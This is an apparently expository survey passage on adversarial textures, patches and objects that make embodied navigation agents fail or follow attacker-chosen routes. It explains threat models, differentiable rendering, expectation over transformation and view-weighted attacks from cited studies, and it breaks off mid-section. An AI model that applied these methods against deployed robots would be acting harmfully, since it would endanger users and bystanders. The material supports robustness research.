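# Adversarial 3D textures and objects against embodied navigation agents

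## Navigation agents and what an attacker can change around them

An embodied navigation agent is a program that moves a robot through a building and chooses each movement using images from the robot's camera. Most research uses a simulated robot in a simulated building. The agent is given household tasks, such as finding the couch, going to the kitchen and waiting by the sink, or reporting the colour of the car in the garage. An adversarial texture or object is a change to the building that makes the agent fail such a task, such as a new pattern on a sofa, a patch on a television or an extra object on a table. The attacker does not alter the agent's software or camera.

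Such changes can work because the agent processes its camera images with neural networks, and a carefully chosen change to an image can alter a network's output even when a person would hardly notice the change. Earlier attacks targeted photographs and stop signs. In their survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation*, Wang, Hu and Mu (2025) cite a 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues as an early attack on navigation agents and describe research on such attacks as still limited.

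### One episode, step by step

An episode is one run of an agent, from its starting position until it issues a stop action or runs out of steps. Within it the agent repeats a short loop: take in an observation, update a memory, act. Mirghasemi and Taheri (2026), in *F2A-ObjectNav*, write the loop for an agent that searches for objects as

$$h_t=(o_1,a_1,o_2,a_2,\dots,o_t),\qquad a_t=\pi(G,h_t)$$

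Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ (a colour image, often with depth), $a_t$ the action, $G$ the goal and $h_t$ the history. The policy $\pi$ can be any combination of networks and rules that turns the goal and the history into the next action. If an attacker repaints a sofa, this directly changes only the observations that show it.

The agent in *History-Augmented Vision-Language Models for Frontier-Based Zero-Shot Object Navigation* (Habibpour and Afghah, 2025) searches for a given object, such as a couch. It has a camera that records colour and depth, and a sensor that tracks its own motion. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees or stop, and it can take at most 500 steps.

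A robot looking for a couch starts without a map. It turns a full circle, and its software uses the depth readings to draw a floor plan of obstacles and mark the frontiers, the edges where known floor meets unexplored space. The software then gives LLaVA-1.6, a vision-language model that takes images and text and produces text, the current image, the word "couch" and a list of the robot's recent actions. The model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of four directions: forward, backward, left and right. The software adds these scores to the floor plan, giving less weight to points that are far away or near the edge of the view, and the robot heads for the frontier with the highest value. When the robot sees the same spot again, the software averages the old and new scores, weighting each by its confidence in that score.

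Meanwhile, an object detector checks the images. When it detects a couch with high confidence (above 0.8, for example), the vision-language model must confirm the detection before another network outlines the couch's pixels and the robot approaches. The episode succeeds if the robot stops with its camera within a metre of a couch. In 50 test episodes with various goal objects and no attack, the agent succeeded 46% of the time.

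A strange pattern on the couch could lower the detector's confidence, lead the model to reject a correct find, or make the doorway score badly from across the hall. Any of these changes where the robot goes next, and therefore which images it receives. Its trajectory, the sequence of positions, views and actions, can then diverge from the one it would have followed. An early error can help the attacker by spoiling the remaining 400 steps, but it may also lead the robot to see the couch from an angle at which the pattern has no effect.

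### Four tasks

The couch search is one of four tasks on which researchers have tested attacks.

| Task | What the agent receives | When the episode succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point-goal navigation (PointNav) | A coordinate | The agent stops within a set distance of it |
| Object-goal navigation (ObjectNav) | A category, such as "chair" | The agent stops near any object of that category |
| Embodied question answering (EQA) | A question about the building | The agent gives the right answer |
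| Vision-and-language navigation (VLN) | A route in ordinary language | The agent stops near the end of the route, usually within 3 m |

Much of this vocabulary comes from a working group's recommendations in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The group insisted on the stop action because an agent "must not merely stumble upon the goal", so an agent that passes the goal and keeps moving has failed. For PointNav, the group suggested a success radius of twice the robot's width, which is 40 centimetres for a typical simulated robot.

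*The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques* reports that PointNav agents succeeded 99.6% of the time in simulation when they had noiseless cameras and motion and always knew their exact position. With realistic noise and no position sensor, the same agents succeeded 0.3% of the time. Some of the earlier success probably depended on the position sensor, which an attacker can't affect by painting surfaces.

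ObjectNav has a more detailed definition of success. In *ObjectNav Revisited*, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) require the robot to issue a stop action at a position it can physically occupy, within about a metre of the object's surface, with at least one pixel of the object in view. They also allow a looser version in which the robot only has to be able to see the object by turning its camera, and the difference matters for attacks that hide an object. Among recent papers, *HiRO-Nav* (2026) requires the object to be in the agent's view at the end, while Mirghasemi and Taheri had people inspect whether the robot had found the correct target.

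*Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017) introduced EQA, a task in which an agent starts at a random place in a house and receives a question such as "What color is the car?" The agent must find the car before it can answer. Das and colleagues scored the agent by how highly it ranked the correct answer among 172 candidates. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) and much of the later work use accuracy instead.

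Question-answering accuracy is a poor guide to what the agent saw. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran a vision-language agent through 200 episodes with 800 multiple-choice questions. It never reached its navigation target, but it answered 45.5% of the questions correctly. The same model scored 45.4% with no images, given only the question, the choices and the name of the target room. It scored 57.4% when the researchers replayed the proper route and gave it the relevant images. An attack that blinded this agent completely would barely change its score, so the agent would look robust if accuracy were the only measure.

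VLN instructions describe a route, for example "go towards the kitchen, and stop near the sink". The 3-metre rule is generous here too, because a robot told to leave a room can pass by stopping just inside the door. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested one system on a real robot. It succeeded 51% of the time when judged by distance alone, but only 37% when it also had to stop where the instruction said.

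### Measures

Success rate (SR) is the share of episodes that end close enough to the goal. Anderson and colleagues proposed a companion measure that also counts the length of the path, success weighted by path length:

$$\mathrm{SPL}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

For each of $N$ episodes, $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent scores 0.5 if it succeeds in half its episodes, always by the shortest path, or if it succeeds in all of them but walks twice as far as necessary. When SPL falls under attack, SR is therefore needed to distinguish failures from detours.

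Batra and colleagues list other weaknesses of SPL. An agent that crosses 30 metres of building and stops just outside the success radius scores zero, the same as one that never moved. Turning on the spot adds nothing to the path length, so an attack that makes an agent spin lowers SPL only if the agent then runs out of steps. Scores from datasets with different path lengths also aren't comparable.

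Distance to goal is how far the agent ends up from the goal. Anderson and colleagues recommend measuring it along the shortest walkable path, since a robot can be half a metre from its goal with a wall in between. *TriHelper* (2024) instead takes the straight-line distance and subtracts the success radius.

For VLN there is also a measure of how closely the agent kept to the described route, normalised dynamic time warping:

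$$\mathrm{nDTW}=\exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{DTW}(R,Q)}{|R|\,d_{\mathrm{th}}}\right)$$

$R$ is the reference path with $|R|$ points, $Q$ the agent's path, and $d_{\mathrm{th}}$ the success radius. DTW pairs the points of the two paths in order so that the total distance between paired points is as small as possible, and returns that total. nDTW is 1 when the paths match exactly. If every reference point pairs with one point 3 metres away and the radius is 3 metres, nDTW is $e^{-1}$, about 0.37. An attack that sends the agent to the correct destination by another route lowers nDTW but does not change SR.

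Papers on attacks also report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked cases in which the attack works. Some papers count each view as a case and others count each whole episode, so an ASR is hard to interpret without knowing which was counted.

### Four ways to build the agent

The first EQA agent, built by Das and colleagues, was a recurrent policy, a network that carries a compressed summary of the past from step to step. A convolutional network turns each image into a list of numbers. A recurrent "planner" combines these with the question and chooses to go forward, turn or stop, and a small "controller" decides whether to repeat that action, up to five times. After the agent stops, a separate module answers the question from the last five frames. The researchers trained the parts on examples of shortest paths, then trained the planner and controller further by reinforcement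 learning, with a reward for correct answers. What the agent sees early in an episode affects its later movements only through the summary.

A modular agent splits the work between an object detector, a map and a planner, and often checks each detection separately. Habibpour and Afghah's couch-finding agent is modular, with a vision-language model doing part of the planning. In Mirghasemi and Taheri's agent, fixed rules coordinate the modules. The agent treats a detection as only a candidate until the robot has moved to a good viewpoint and a second module has confirmed it, and it remembers the candidates it has rejected. To make the agent accept a false detection, an attacker has to fool both the detector and the second module. Hiding a real object may be easier, because a single wrong rejection can stay in memory. Without any attack, this agent succeeded in 84% of 25 episodes in the AI2-THOR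 simulator, and in 40% and 44% in two others.

Other agents use a transformer and keep their visual history. HAMT, a VLN agent covered in the survey by Wang, Sheng and colleagues, stores past observations as a sequence of tokens, and its attention layers can use any of them at each decision. A related agent, DUET, arranges the places it has visited in a graph. Because these agents keep their history, a misleading view from step 3 can still affect the decision at step 30, but so can all the accurate views in between.

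In the fourth design, a vision-language model chooses the agent's movements. NaVid takes the instruction and the colour video so far and outputs the next movement as text, without a map or depth sensor. The model doesn't have to be trained in navigation. *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents in which a general-purpose model such as Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 chooses every movement. The main task is finding faults in simulated worlds, and the paper also tests agents on embodied questions about scans of real buildings. In the paper's own system, six copies of a small model explore in parallel, and Gemini 4 Argon only reviews the recordings. This system did about as well at finding faults as Gemini 4 Argon exploring alone, at less than a quarter of the cost. An attacker would have to mislead six exploring agents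 instead of one.

The last three designs are all in use in 2026, often in combination. Wang, Sheng and colleagues classify about 54% of published VLN methods, including HAMT and DUET, as agents that rank candidate waypoints and leave movement to a separate controller. They see the field moving towards large pretrained models. *Hierarchical Floorplan-Guided Vision-Language Exploration for Embodied Question Answering* (2026) combines a vision-language planner with a running record of rooms and objects. Recurrent policies have mostly fallen out of use. The first one for VLN, in 2018, succeeded in about 20% of episodes in unfamiliar buildings, and DUET with much more training data has since reached 85%. Weaknesses that older attack papers found in small recurrent networks may therefore not carry over to newer agents.

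### The buildings

The EQA-v1 dataset of Das and colleagues has over 5,000 questions about more than 750 synthetic houses. People drew the houses with an online interior-design tool, and the House3D simulator lets an agent move through them. Matterport3D consists of scans of 90 real buildings, and HM3D is a later collection of the same kind. Many researchers load both into Habitat, a simulator that keeps the buildings, the rendering and the tasks in separate layers (*Habitat*, 2019). Because the layers are separate, a PointNav agent and an ObjectNav agent can in principle encounter the same altered couch in the same living room.

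In a drawn house, a sofa is usually a separate object with its own texture (the image wrapped around a 3D model to give its surface colour), and an attacker can easily replace that image. In a scan, the sofa is normally part of one continuous surface whose colours include the lighting from the day of the scan, so the attacker has to cut the sofa out or add a new object.

The simulators also differ in how the agent moves. *A Survey on Improving Human Robot Collaboration through Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Yakolli, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) describes the original VLN benchmark, Room-to-Room, which uses Matterport3D's panoramas. The agent jumps between fixed viewpoints on a graph. Matterport3D has 10,800 panoramas, about 120 per building, so an attacker who knows the building could list every place from which the agent could see a given chair. A later version, VLN-CE, lets the agent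 move freely in small steps, as do Habitat's other tasks, so the attacker faces a practically endless range of distances and angles. Anderson and colleagues recommended free movement because it is closer to what a real robot does.

Neither kind of simulation is very close to a real robot. Wang, Sheng and colleagues tested a camera-only agent that succeeded 61% of the time in simulation. On a wheeled robot, it succeeded 22% of the time and collided with something in 51% of episodes. A second system, with a panoramic camera and a laser scanner, succeeded in 51% and collided in 7%. The researchers caution that the two robots differed in too many ways to credit any single part. The laser scanner is still relevant to texture attacks because it measures shape, which a new surface pattern doesn't change.

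### What the attacker may alter, know and want

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that alters a model's output. For a navigation agent whose model $F$ maps the view $V_t$ to a command, it is a view $V_t+\delta_t$ for which

$$F(V_t+\delta_t)\neq F(V_t),\qquad \|\delta_t\|\le\varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The notation follows Wang, Hu and Mu, who state the limit in words, saying that people usually cannot detect the change.

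A scene-fixed perturbation, such as a pattern painted on a sofa, affects the agent's image only when the sofa is in view. It may cover a few pixels from across the room and perhaps half the image from close up, so the attacker can't choose $\delta_t$ freely for each frame. A camera-fixed perturbation is a pattern added to the agent's image itself, so it is present in every frame. The distinction matters because a camera-fixed perturbation requires access to the camera or its image stream, while a visitor, a landlord or a furniture seller could alter a sofa. The safety survey divides attacks into physical ones, which act through the environment, and model-based ones, such as hidden triggers planted in a model or prompts that get around its safeguards. It classes a 2023 attack by Ying and colleagues as physical, although that attack applies a constant pattern to each input frame and is therefore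 camera-fixed.

An attack confined to the scene may only change the colours of an existing surface, or it may attach a patch or add an object of any shape. A new object can block the agent's path and appears in depth readings, so part of its effect may be unrelated to its pattern.

What the attacker knows matters as much. In a white-box attack, they have the model's weights and gradients and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, they have neither, so they must either try changes and watch what the agent does, or compute a change on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. In the safety survey's table, all three attacks that put a pattern, patch or object in front of an indoor navigation agent are white-box. White-box access is a strong assumption for an agent that runs on Gemini 4 Argon, whose weights are not public. It is a weaker assumption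 for the many VLN agents that start from a model anyone can download, though the attacker would still lack the weight changes from further training.

An attacker may also know details of the episode, such as the layout of the building, the goal or instruction, the starting position and the route. A landlord knows the layout but not what the tenant will ask the robot to do. An attacker who knows all of these details and has the agent's weights can simulate the whole episode and fit the texture to the exact views the robot will have. If an attack succeeds under those conditions, that is only weak evidence that a landlord could carry it out.

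Finally, the attacker may want the agent to fail in any way, or may want a specific behaviour, such as stopping in the hallway, entering the bedroom or answering "blue". Failure is easier to cause because any wrong outcome counts, but it is also easier to overstate. Habibpour and Afghah's agent failed in 54% of its episodes without any attack, so reports of failure rates under attack need to include the rate for the same episodes without the attack. For a specific behaviour, they need to include how often the agent does it without the attack.

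## How a change to a surface is computed from the agent's error

An attacker who has the agent's weights can calculate, for every dot of a sofa's texture, whether making it slightly redder or darker would push the agent's output further from the correct one. The attacker then shifts all the dots a little in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. Neural networks are trained with the same calculation, except that the attacker changes the texture instead of the network, and increases the error instead of reducing it.

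### From texture to error and back

Let $x$ be the texture and $c$ the conditions under which the camera sees it, such as position, angle and light. A renderer $R$, the program that draws the scene, turns these into an image $I$. The agent's model $F$ turns the image into an output $y$, and a loss function $L$ scores that output:

$$I=R(x,c),\qquad y=F(I),\qquad \ell=L(y)$$

The loss $\ell$ is higher the more wrong the output is. To raise it, the attacker needs to know how it responds to the texture, which the chain rule gives as a product of three rates:

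$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial I}\cdot\frac{\partial I}{\partial x}$$

Suppose a pixel takes 70% of its colour from one dot of the texture, and brightening the pixel raises the loss at a rate of 0.5. The dot's gradient through that pixel is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The attacker adds up these products over every pixel in which the dot appears.

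The choice of loss depends on what the attacker wants. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) lowered the probability that a question-answering agent's model gave to the correct answer. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2024) raised the error of Mask R-CNN, the network that finds and outlines objects for the agent. The gradient in the second attack doesn't pass through the agent's map or planner, so a successful step makes the object harder to detect but doesn't guarantee a failed episode.

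To cause a specific behaviour, the attacker instead raises the probability of that behaviour. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) did this for whole routes in *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*. Picking the highest-scoring action is a discrete choice with no useful gradient, so they scored each step as if the agent had already followed the attacker's route up to that point. The gradient then only has to pass through the images and the action probabilities.

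After each calculation the attacker takes a small step. Chen and colleagues used the simple rule

$$x\leftarrow x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}\right)$$

which moves every colour value up or down by the same amount $\alpha$, and repeated it 100 times. Yang and colleagues used Adam, a method that adapts the step size to each value, for 300 rounds. They also blocked changes to anything but the chosen object, and after each step they pulled back any colour that had strayed too far from the original.

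### Why the simulator's renderer breaks the chain

Simulators usually store objects as meshes of small triangles and draw them by rasterisation. As *GenDR* (2022) describes it, the program first calculates where each triangle falls on the screen. Then, for each pixel, it finds the triangles that cover it and shows the one nearest to the camera.

As an object moves, the corners of its triangles move smoothly across the screen, but the triangle drawn at each pixel changes abruptly. Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017) explain in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* that when a corner moves slightly, most pixels keep their colour and a few at the triangle's edge switch suddenly. The derivative of a pixel's colour with respect to the corner's position is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use it to work out which way to bend the arm of a sofa.

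Colour is easier. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, point out that once the camera and the object are fixed, a simple renderer only mixes texture colours:

$$R(x,c)=M_c\,x+b_c$$

Each row of the matrix $M_c$ lists how much each dot of the texture contributes to one pixel, and $b_c$ is the background. The rate $\partial I/\partial x$ is $M_c$, so for an attacker who only repaints surfaces, the obstacle is the practical one of obtaining $M_c$. An ordinary renderer computes these weights while it draws but returns only the finished picture. Athalye and colleagues modified a renderer to also output which point of the texture each pixel came from, and rebuilt $M_c$ and $b_c$ for every new pose.

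A differentiable renderer supplies the missing rates directly. Kato and colleagues' Neural 3D Mesh Renderer draws the same picture as a standard rasteriser but replaces the zero gradient with an approximate one. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.2, a triangle of brightness 0.8 lies beside it, and the triangle's corner would have to move three pixels for its edge to reach the pixel's centre. The renderer treats the sudden change of 0.6 as a gradual slope of 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 per pixel. It passes this slope back only if making the pixel brighter would reduce the loss, because moving the corner that way can't make the pixel darker. The renderer blends neighbouring dots in a texture smoothly, so texture gradients don't need this approximation.

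Liu and colleagues replaced the simulator's own renderer with this one. *Soft Rasterizer* (2019) points out that it passes no gradient to triangles hidden behind others. This matters little when an attacker changes only the paint, since the colour of a hidden surface doesn't affect the image, but it matters more when the attacker wants to change an object's shape and bring a hidden part into view.

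Yang and colleagues used PyTorch3D, whose renderer has one component that selects the triangles affecting each pixel and another that computes the colours. According to *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (2020), the renderer gives gradients for all of its inputs, including camera, shape, light and texture. Chen and colleagues used Mitsuba 3, a physics-based renderer, with simulated lamps or uniform lighting.

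Differentiable rendering takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, Yang and colleagues simplified the building meshes, lowered the texture resolution and rendered new images for only three viewpoints per route, leaving out the parts of each panorama that did not show the object. One attack still took about 40 minutes on a data-centre graphics card for their shorter routes and 90 minutes for the longer ones.

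Some attacks do not use gradients. *AdvNav* (2026) presents a black-box attack in which the attacker observes how an instruction-following agent behaves, tunes the strength of the noise in the agent's visual input, and refines the noise pattern with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps and recombines the patterns that disrupt the agent most. The attack works on an agent built on GPT-4V, whose weights are not public. This kind of search needs no substitute renderer, but the attacker has to run the agent repeatedly.

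### One texture for many views

A texture that fools the model from one position may fail from another. A navigation agent sees a sofa from the doorway, then from the side, then from close up, and the attacker's single texture has to work in all of these views.

The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2017 for image classifiers. The attacker chooses a distribution $C$ of viewing conditions and looks for the altered texture $x'$ that does best on average over it:

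$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\ell\big(F(R(x',c))\big)-\lambda\,d\big(R(x',c),R(x,c)\big)\Big]$$

In Athalye and colleagues' version, $\ell$ is the log-probability of the wrong class the attacker has chosen. The second term penalises visible change. The function $d$ measures the difference between the altered and original objects after rendering, in a colour space where distances roughly match what people perceive, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The attacker can't compute the average over every possible view, so each step estimates it from a sample of views. Athalye and colleagues used 40 poses per step, at least eight of them new.

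The choice and weighting of views can reverse the change an attacker makes to a texture. For example, a single texture value might have a loss gradient of +0.8 in one view and −0.3 in another. The average is +0.25, so the attacker raises the value. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.08 in the first view and lowers it by about 0.03 in the second. This weakens the attack in the second view, but it is still the best single step for the average. If the attacker had sampled the second view three times as often as the first, the average would have been −0.025 and the attacker would have lowered the value.

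The method worked well on isolated objects. Athalye and colleagues made 200 textures for ten 3D models, including a sofa. On average, the classifier assigned the attacker's chosen class in 83.4% of sampled poses, compared with 0.01% for the original textures. They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball as an espresso in 59.

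Those results covered any rotation of the object but only a narrow range of distances, with the farthest camera 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. An agent crossing a living room may start five times as far from the sofa as it ends up. Athalye and colleagues warn that EOT gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution, and that a wider distribution generally requires a larger change to the texture.

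The navigation studies sampled few views. For each object, Liu and colleagues used five camera positions one metre away, spread over a half circle, so they left out the view from across the room. Chen and colleagues placed virtual cameras in rings around a television and kept the views in which the detector recognised it. The detector missed the unaltered television in 19% of test views. A patch optimised from one view raised that to 74%, and a patch optimised from 20 views raised it to 89%. Yang and colleagues also averaged over instructions and earlier routes, because their agent's next move depends on both.

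An average can also conceal views in which the attack regularly fails. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that patterns for hiding cars from detectors failed at similar angles, regardless of which of three earlier EOT methods had produced them. It therefore keeps a running difficulty score for each combination of angle, distance and light, and samples the hard combinations more often. In the two-view example, this would give more weight to the side view.

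### Earlier attacks on static scenes and newer renderers

Two 2019 methods, MeshAdv by Xiao and colleagues and another by Zeng and colleagues, had already combined differentiable rendering with adversarial attacks. Both changed the shape or texture of 3D objects to mislead image-recognition models. They treated the scene as static and did not account for an agent that moves and remembers.

Liu and colleagues used MeshAdv and the method of Zeng and colleagues, both designed for still images, as baselines against the question-answering agent of Das and colleagues. On questions that began 30 steps from the target, MeshAdv cut the agent's accuracy from 44.2% to 15.3%, and Zeng and colleagues' method cut it to 16.4%. Neither attack changed the agent's movement much. When the agent started 50 steps away, it normally stopped 3.82 metres from the target, compared with 3.90 and 3.88 metres under the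 two attacks. Liu and colleagues' own attack, which uses the agent's history, increased that distance to 5.58 metres.

More recent work on physical camouflage replaces the triangle mesh with Gaussian splatting. This technique represents an object as many soft, coloured ellipsoids, which a program fits to photographs taken from several sides, so an attacker can start from a real object such as a sofa. To draw a view, the program projects each ellipsoid onto the image as a blurred spot and blends the spots according to their opacity. Every step has a usable gradient, and the result looks much more like a photograph than a simplified mesh does.

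Lou and colleagues describe a flaw in the standard version, which stores each ellipsoid's colour as a function of viewing direction so that highlights and shading look right. The attack can exploit this freedom. In the two-view example, it could satisfy both views by raising the texture value seen from the doorway and lowering the value seen from the side, but no paint behaves like that. Lou and colleagues therefore separate the surface's own colour from the light falling on it and let the attack change only the surface colour. The same separation would help with scanned buildings, whose surface colours also include the lighting.

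### Comparing perturbation budgets

The four main attacks on indoor agents limit the change in different ways. The fourth, *Disrupting Vision-Language Model-Driven Navigation Services via Adversarial Object Fusion* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025), treats an object as a cloud of coloured points and alters both the colours and the shape.

| Attack | What may change | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Mainly the textures of several objects | Each colour value in the rendered image may change by at most 32 of 255 levels |
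| Yang and colleagues | The texture of one object | Each colour value in the texture may change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | A patch on one object | The size of the patch and its learned opacity, with no stated limit on colour |
| Xie and colleagues | The points that make up one object | An upper bound on the change, plus a penalty for differences in colour and shape |

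The first two limits can't be compared directly, because one applies to the texture and the other to the image, and lighting affects how much a texture change alters the image. Under full light, a texture change of 0.3 changes the image by about 76 of 255 levels, far outside Liu and colleagues' limit of 32. In a dim corner where the surface reflects 40% of full brightness, the same texture change becomes an image change of 0.12, or about 31 levels, which is just inside the limit. Distance matters too. If neighbouring dots change by +0.3 and −0.3 and the camera is so far away that one pixel covers both, the image does not change at all.

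If a patch has colour $p$ and opacity $\alpha$, and the surface beneath it has colour $s$, the camera sees $\alpha p+(1-\alpha)s$. Chen and colleagues started with an opacity of 0.6 and then trained it. At 0.6, a white patch on a dark television of brightness 0.1 raises the brightness the camera sees by 0.54. That is more than four times the change Liu and colleagues allow, although it affects only the patch and not a whole sofa.

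Xie and colleagues' penalty adds the squared difference in colour to the Chamfer distance, a measure of shape:

$$L_{\mathrm{CD}}(O',O)=\sum_{p\in O'}\min_{q\in O}\|p-q\|^2+\sum_{q\in O}\min_{p\in O'}\|q-p\|^2$$

The shape penalty sums the squared distance from each point of the altered object $O'$ to the nearest point of the original $O$, and from each point of $O$ to the nearest point of $O'$. Its weight relative to the colour penalty depends on the unit of length. If coordinates are in metres, moving one point by two centimetres adds at most about 0.0008, while changing one of its colour values by 0.1 adds 0.01. In centimetres, the same movement adds up to 8. Under a penalty, the attack may still make a large visible change if that increases the loss enough, whereas a hard limit rules the change out.

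Liu and colleagues measured change after rendering because shape and colour have different units. However, texture and shape changes of the same measured size were not equally visible. They altered either the texture or the shape of 30 objects within the same limit of 32 levels and asked online workers to name them. The workers chose the right category 83.3% of the time for the altered textures and 32.7% for the altered shapes.

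A larger budget doesn't necessarily make an attack much stronger. When Yang and colleagues raised the budget from 0.1 to 0.3 and then to 0.5, the share of test episodes that ended at the attacker's destination rose from 16.3% to 19.1% and then to 22.5%. Keeping the budget at 0.3 and doubling the number of optimisation rounds gave 26.5%. An attack with a smaller budget and more rounds may therefore beat one with a larger budget and fewer rounds, so success rates from different studies can't be ranked by budget alone.

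### What happens when the renderer changes

An attacker who optimises a texture in one renderer fits it to that renderer's lighting, colours and blurring, but the agent then sees it through another renderer or a real camera.

To test this, Liu and colleagues computed textures with the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, saved the altered scenes to files and loaded them into the simulator's original renderer, which uses OpenGL, a standard graphics interface. The textures still harmed all four question-answering agents, but less than before. Liu and colleagues note that attacks on 3D scenes are generally harder than attacks on images, and they offer three explanations for the weaker effect. First, saving the textures as JPG files compresses them and loses detail. Second, the two renderers have different settings, so they draw the same scene slightly differently, and small differences can spoil an adversarial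 pattern. Third, the optimisation may have fitted the pattern too closely to its original conditions, or not closely enough.

These are conjectures. Compression would be easy to remove, but differences in rendering would remain. Athalye and colleagues show how an attacker might allow for those differences. Before printing their turtle, they added camera noise and random shifts in brightness and colour to the conditions they averaged over, because colours varied from one print to the next. Liu and colleagues sampled five views that differed in camera position but not in colour error or compression, so their result probably understates how well a more careful attack could transfer to another renderer.

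Chen and colleagues optimised a partly transparent patch in Mitsuba 3 and then ran the navigation episodes in Habitat. Habitat's renderer does not support transparent materials, so the patch looks more conspicuous there than the one they designed, which may work in the attacker's favour. The navigation results therefore can't be combined with the Mitsuba images to claim that a barely visible patch stopped the agent.

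Yang and colleagues computed and tested their attacks in the same renderer, so their results don't show whether the attacks transfer. They did measure how much the renderer alone affects HAMT, the instruction-following agent they attacked. With no objects altered, HAMT succeeded in 75.61% of episodes with the original photographs of the buildings and in 69.64% with images rendered from the simplified scans. On a second dataset with longer routes, its success rate fell from 59.37% to 53.00%. Comparing attacked renderings with clean photographs would therefore overstate the attack's effect by about six points. Yang and colleagues avoided this by using clean renderings as their baseline.

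The best evidence that an adversarial pattern can survive a change of renderer, and even printing, comes from cars. Lou and colleagues computed their camouflage with Gaussian splatting and tested it on images from the driving simulator CARLA. Across six detectors, average precision, a detection score that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.61 for an unpainted car to 0.07, compared with 0.13 for the best earlier camouflage. They had optimised the pattern against only one of the six. When they printed it on stickers for a 1:24 scale model car, it lowered average precision by about 0.06 more than the best competing method. The pattern had much less effect on two larger vision models, lowering DINO's score from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP's from 0.94 to 0.67. A car alone on a road is also an easier target than a sofa that an agent glimpses between other furniture.

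## Choosing which views and objects to attack over an episode

A navigation agent answering a question may pass dozens of objects in a house, most of which have little effect on its answer. The attacker has to decide which objects to repaint and how much weight to give each of the agent's views. Liu and colleagues made both choices in their attack on question-answering agents by estimating how much the answer depended on each recent view. They call the attack spatiotemporal because it uses what the agent saw over time and the objects around it.

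### From recorded views to repainted objects

Liu and colleagues' attack starts from a recorded run of the agent. The attacker takes the last $N$ views, $\mathbf{H}=\{I_{t-N},\dots,I_{t-1}\}$, and computes $P(y\mid\mathbf{H})$, the probability that the agent's model assigns to the correct answer $y$. The answering module uses only the last five frames, so five views cover all of its visual input.

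The agent's convolutional network turns each view into a stack of grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly some visual pattern appears at each place in the image. The attacker calculates how $P$ would change if each cell rose slightly, averages the results within each map, adds up the averages, and replaces a negative total with zero:

$$g_{t,n}=\frac{1}{uv}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial P}{\partial Z^{n}_{t,i,j}},\qquad w_t=\max\big(0,\;g_{t,1}+g_{t,2}+\dots+g_{t,r}\big)$$

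Here $g_{t,n}$ is the average for the $n$-th feature map of view $t$, and $Z^{n}_{t,i,j}$ is the cell at position $(i,j)$ in that map. The chosen layer has $r$ maps, each $u$ by $v$ cells, and $w_t$ is the score of view $t$.

Suppose the question is "What room is the chessboard located in?" and the attacker has three views: one from the doorway, one facing the sofa and one facing a bare wall. If their totals are 0.2, 1.4 and −0.5, the scores after clipping are 0.2, 1.4 and 0. The attacker then normalises them:

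$$\bar{w}_t=\frac{w_t-\mu}{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, unrelated to the perturbation budget. In the example the mean is 0.533 and the variance is 0.382, so the weights are about −0.87 for the doorway, 2.27 for the sofa view and −1.40 for the wall.

Next, the attacker keeps the $K$ views with the highest weights and lists the objects in them. Liu and colleagues used $K=3$ and attacked every object they found, usually no more than five or six. The update for each object is

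$$\phi_m\leftarrow\phi_m+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[x_m\in\Phi(S_k)\big]\;\tilde{w}_k\;\nabla_{\phi_m}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(x_m,y;F,R)$$

where

- $x_m$ is the $m$-th object and $\phi_m$ its texture (or its shape, if the attacker changes that);
- $S_k$ is the $k$-th selected view and $\Phi(S_k)$ the set of objects in it;
- $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the object is in the view and 0 if it isn't;
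- $\tilde{w}_k$ is the weight of the view;
- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the attack loss, which Liu and colleagues set equal to the probability of the correct answer;
- $F$ is the agent's model and $R$ the differentiable renderer.

If the sofa is visible in both the doorway view and the sofa view, its texture receives a weighted gradient from each. The wall view contributes nothing to the sofa's update.

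The full objective also includes a penalty for visible change:

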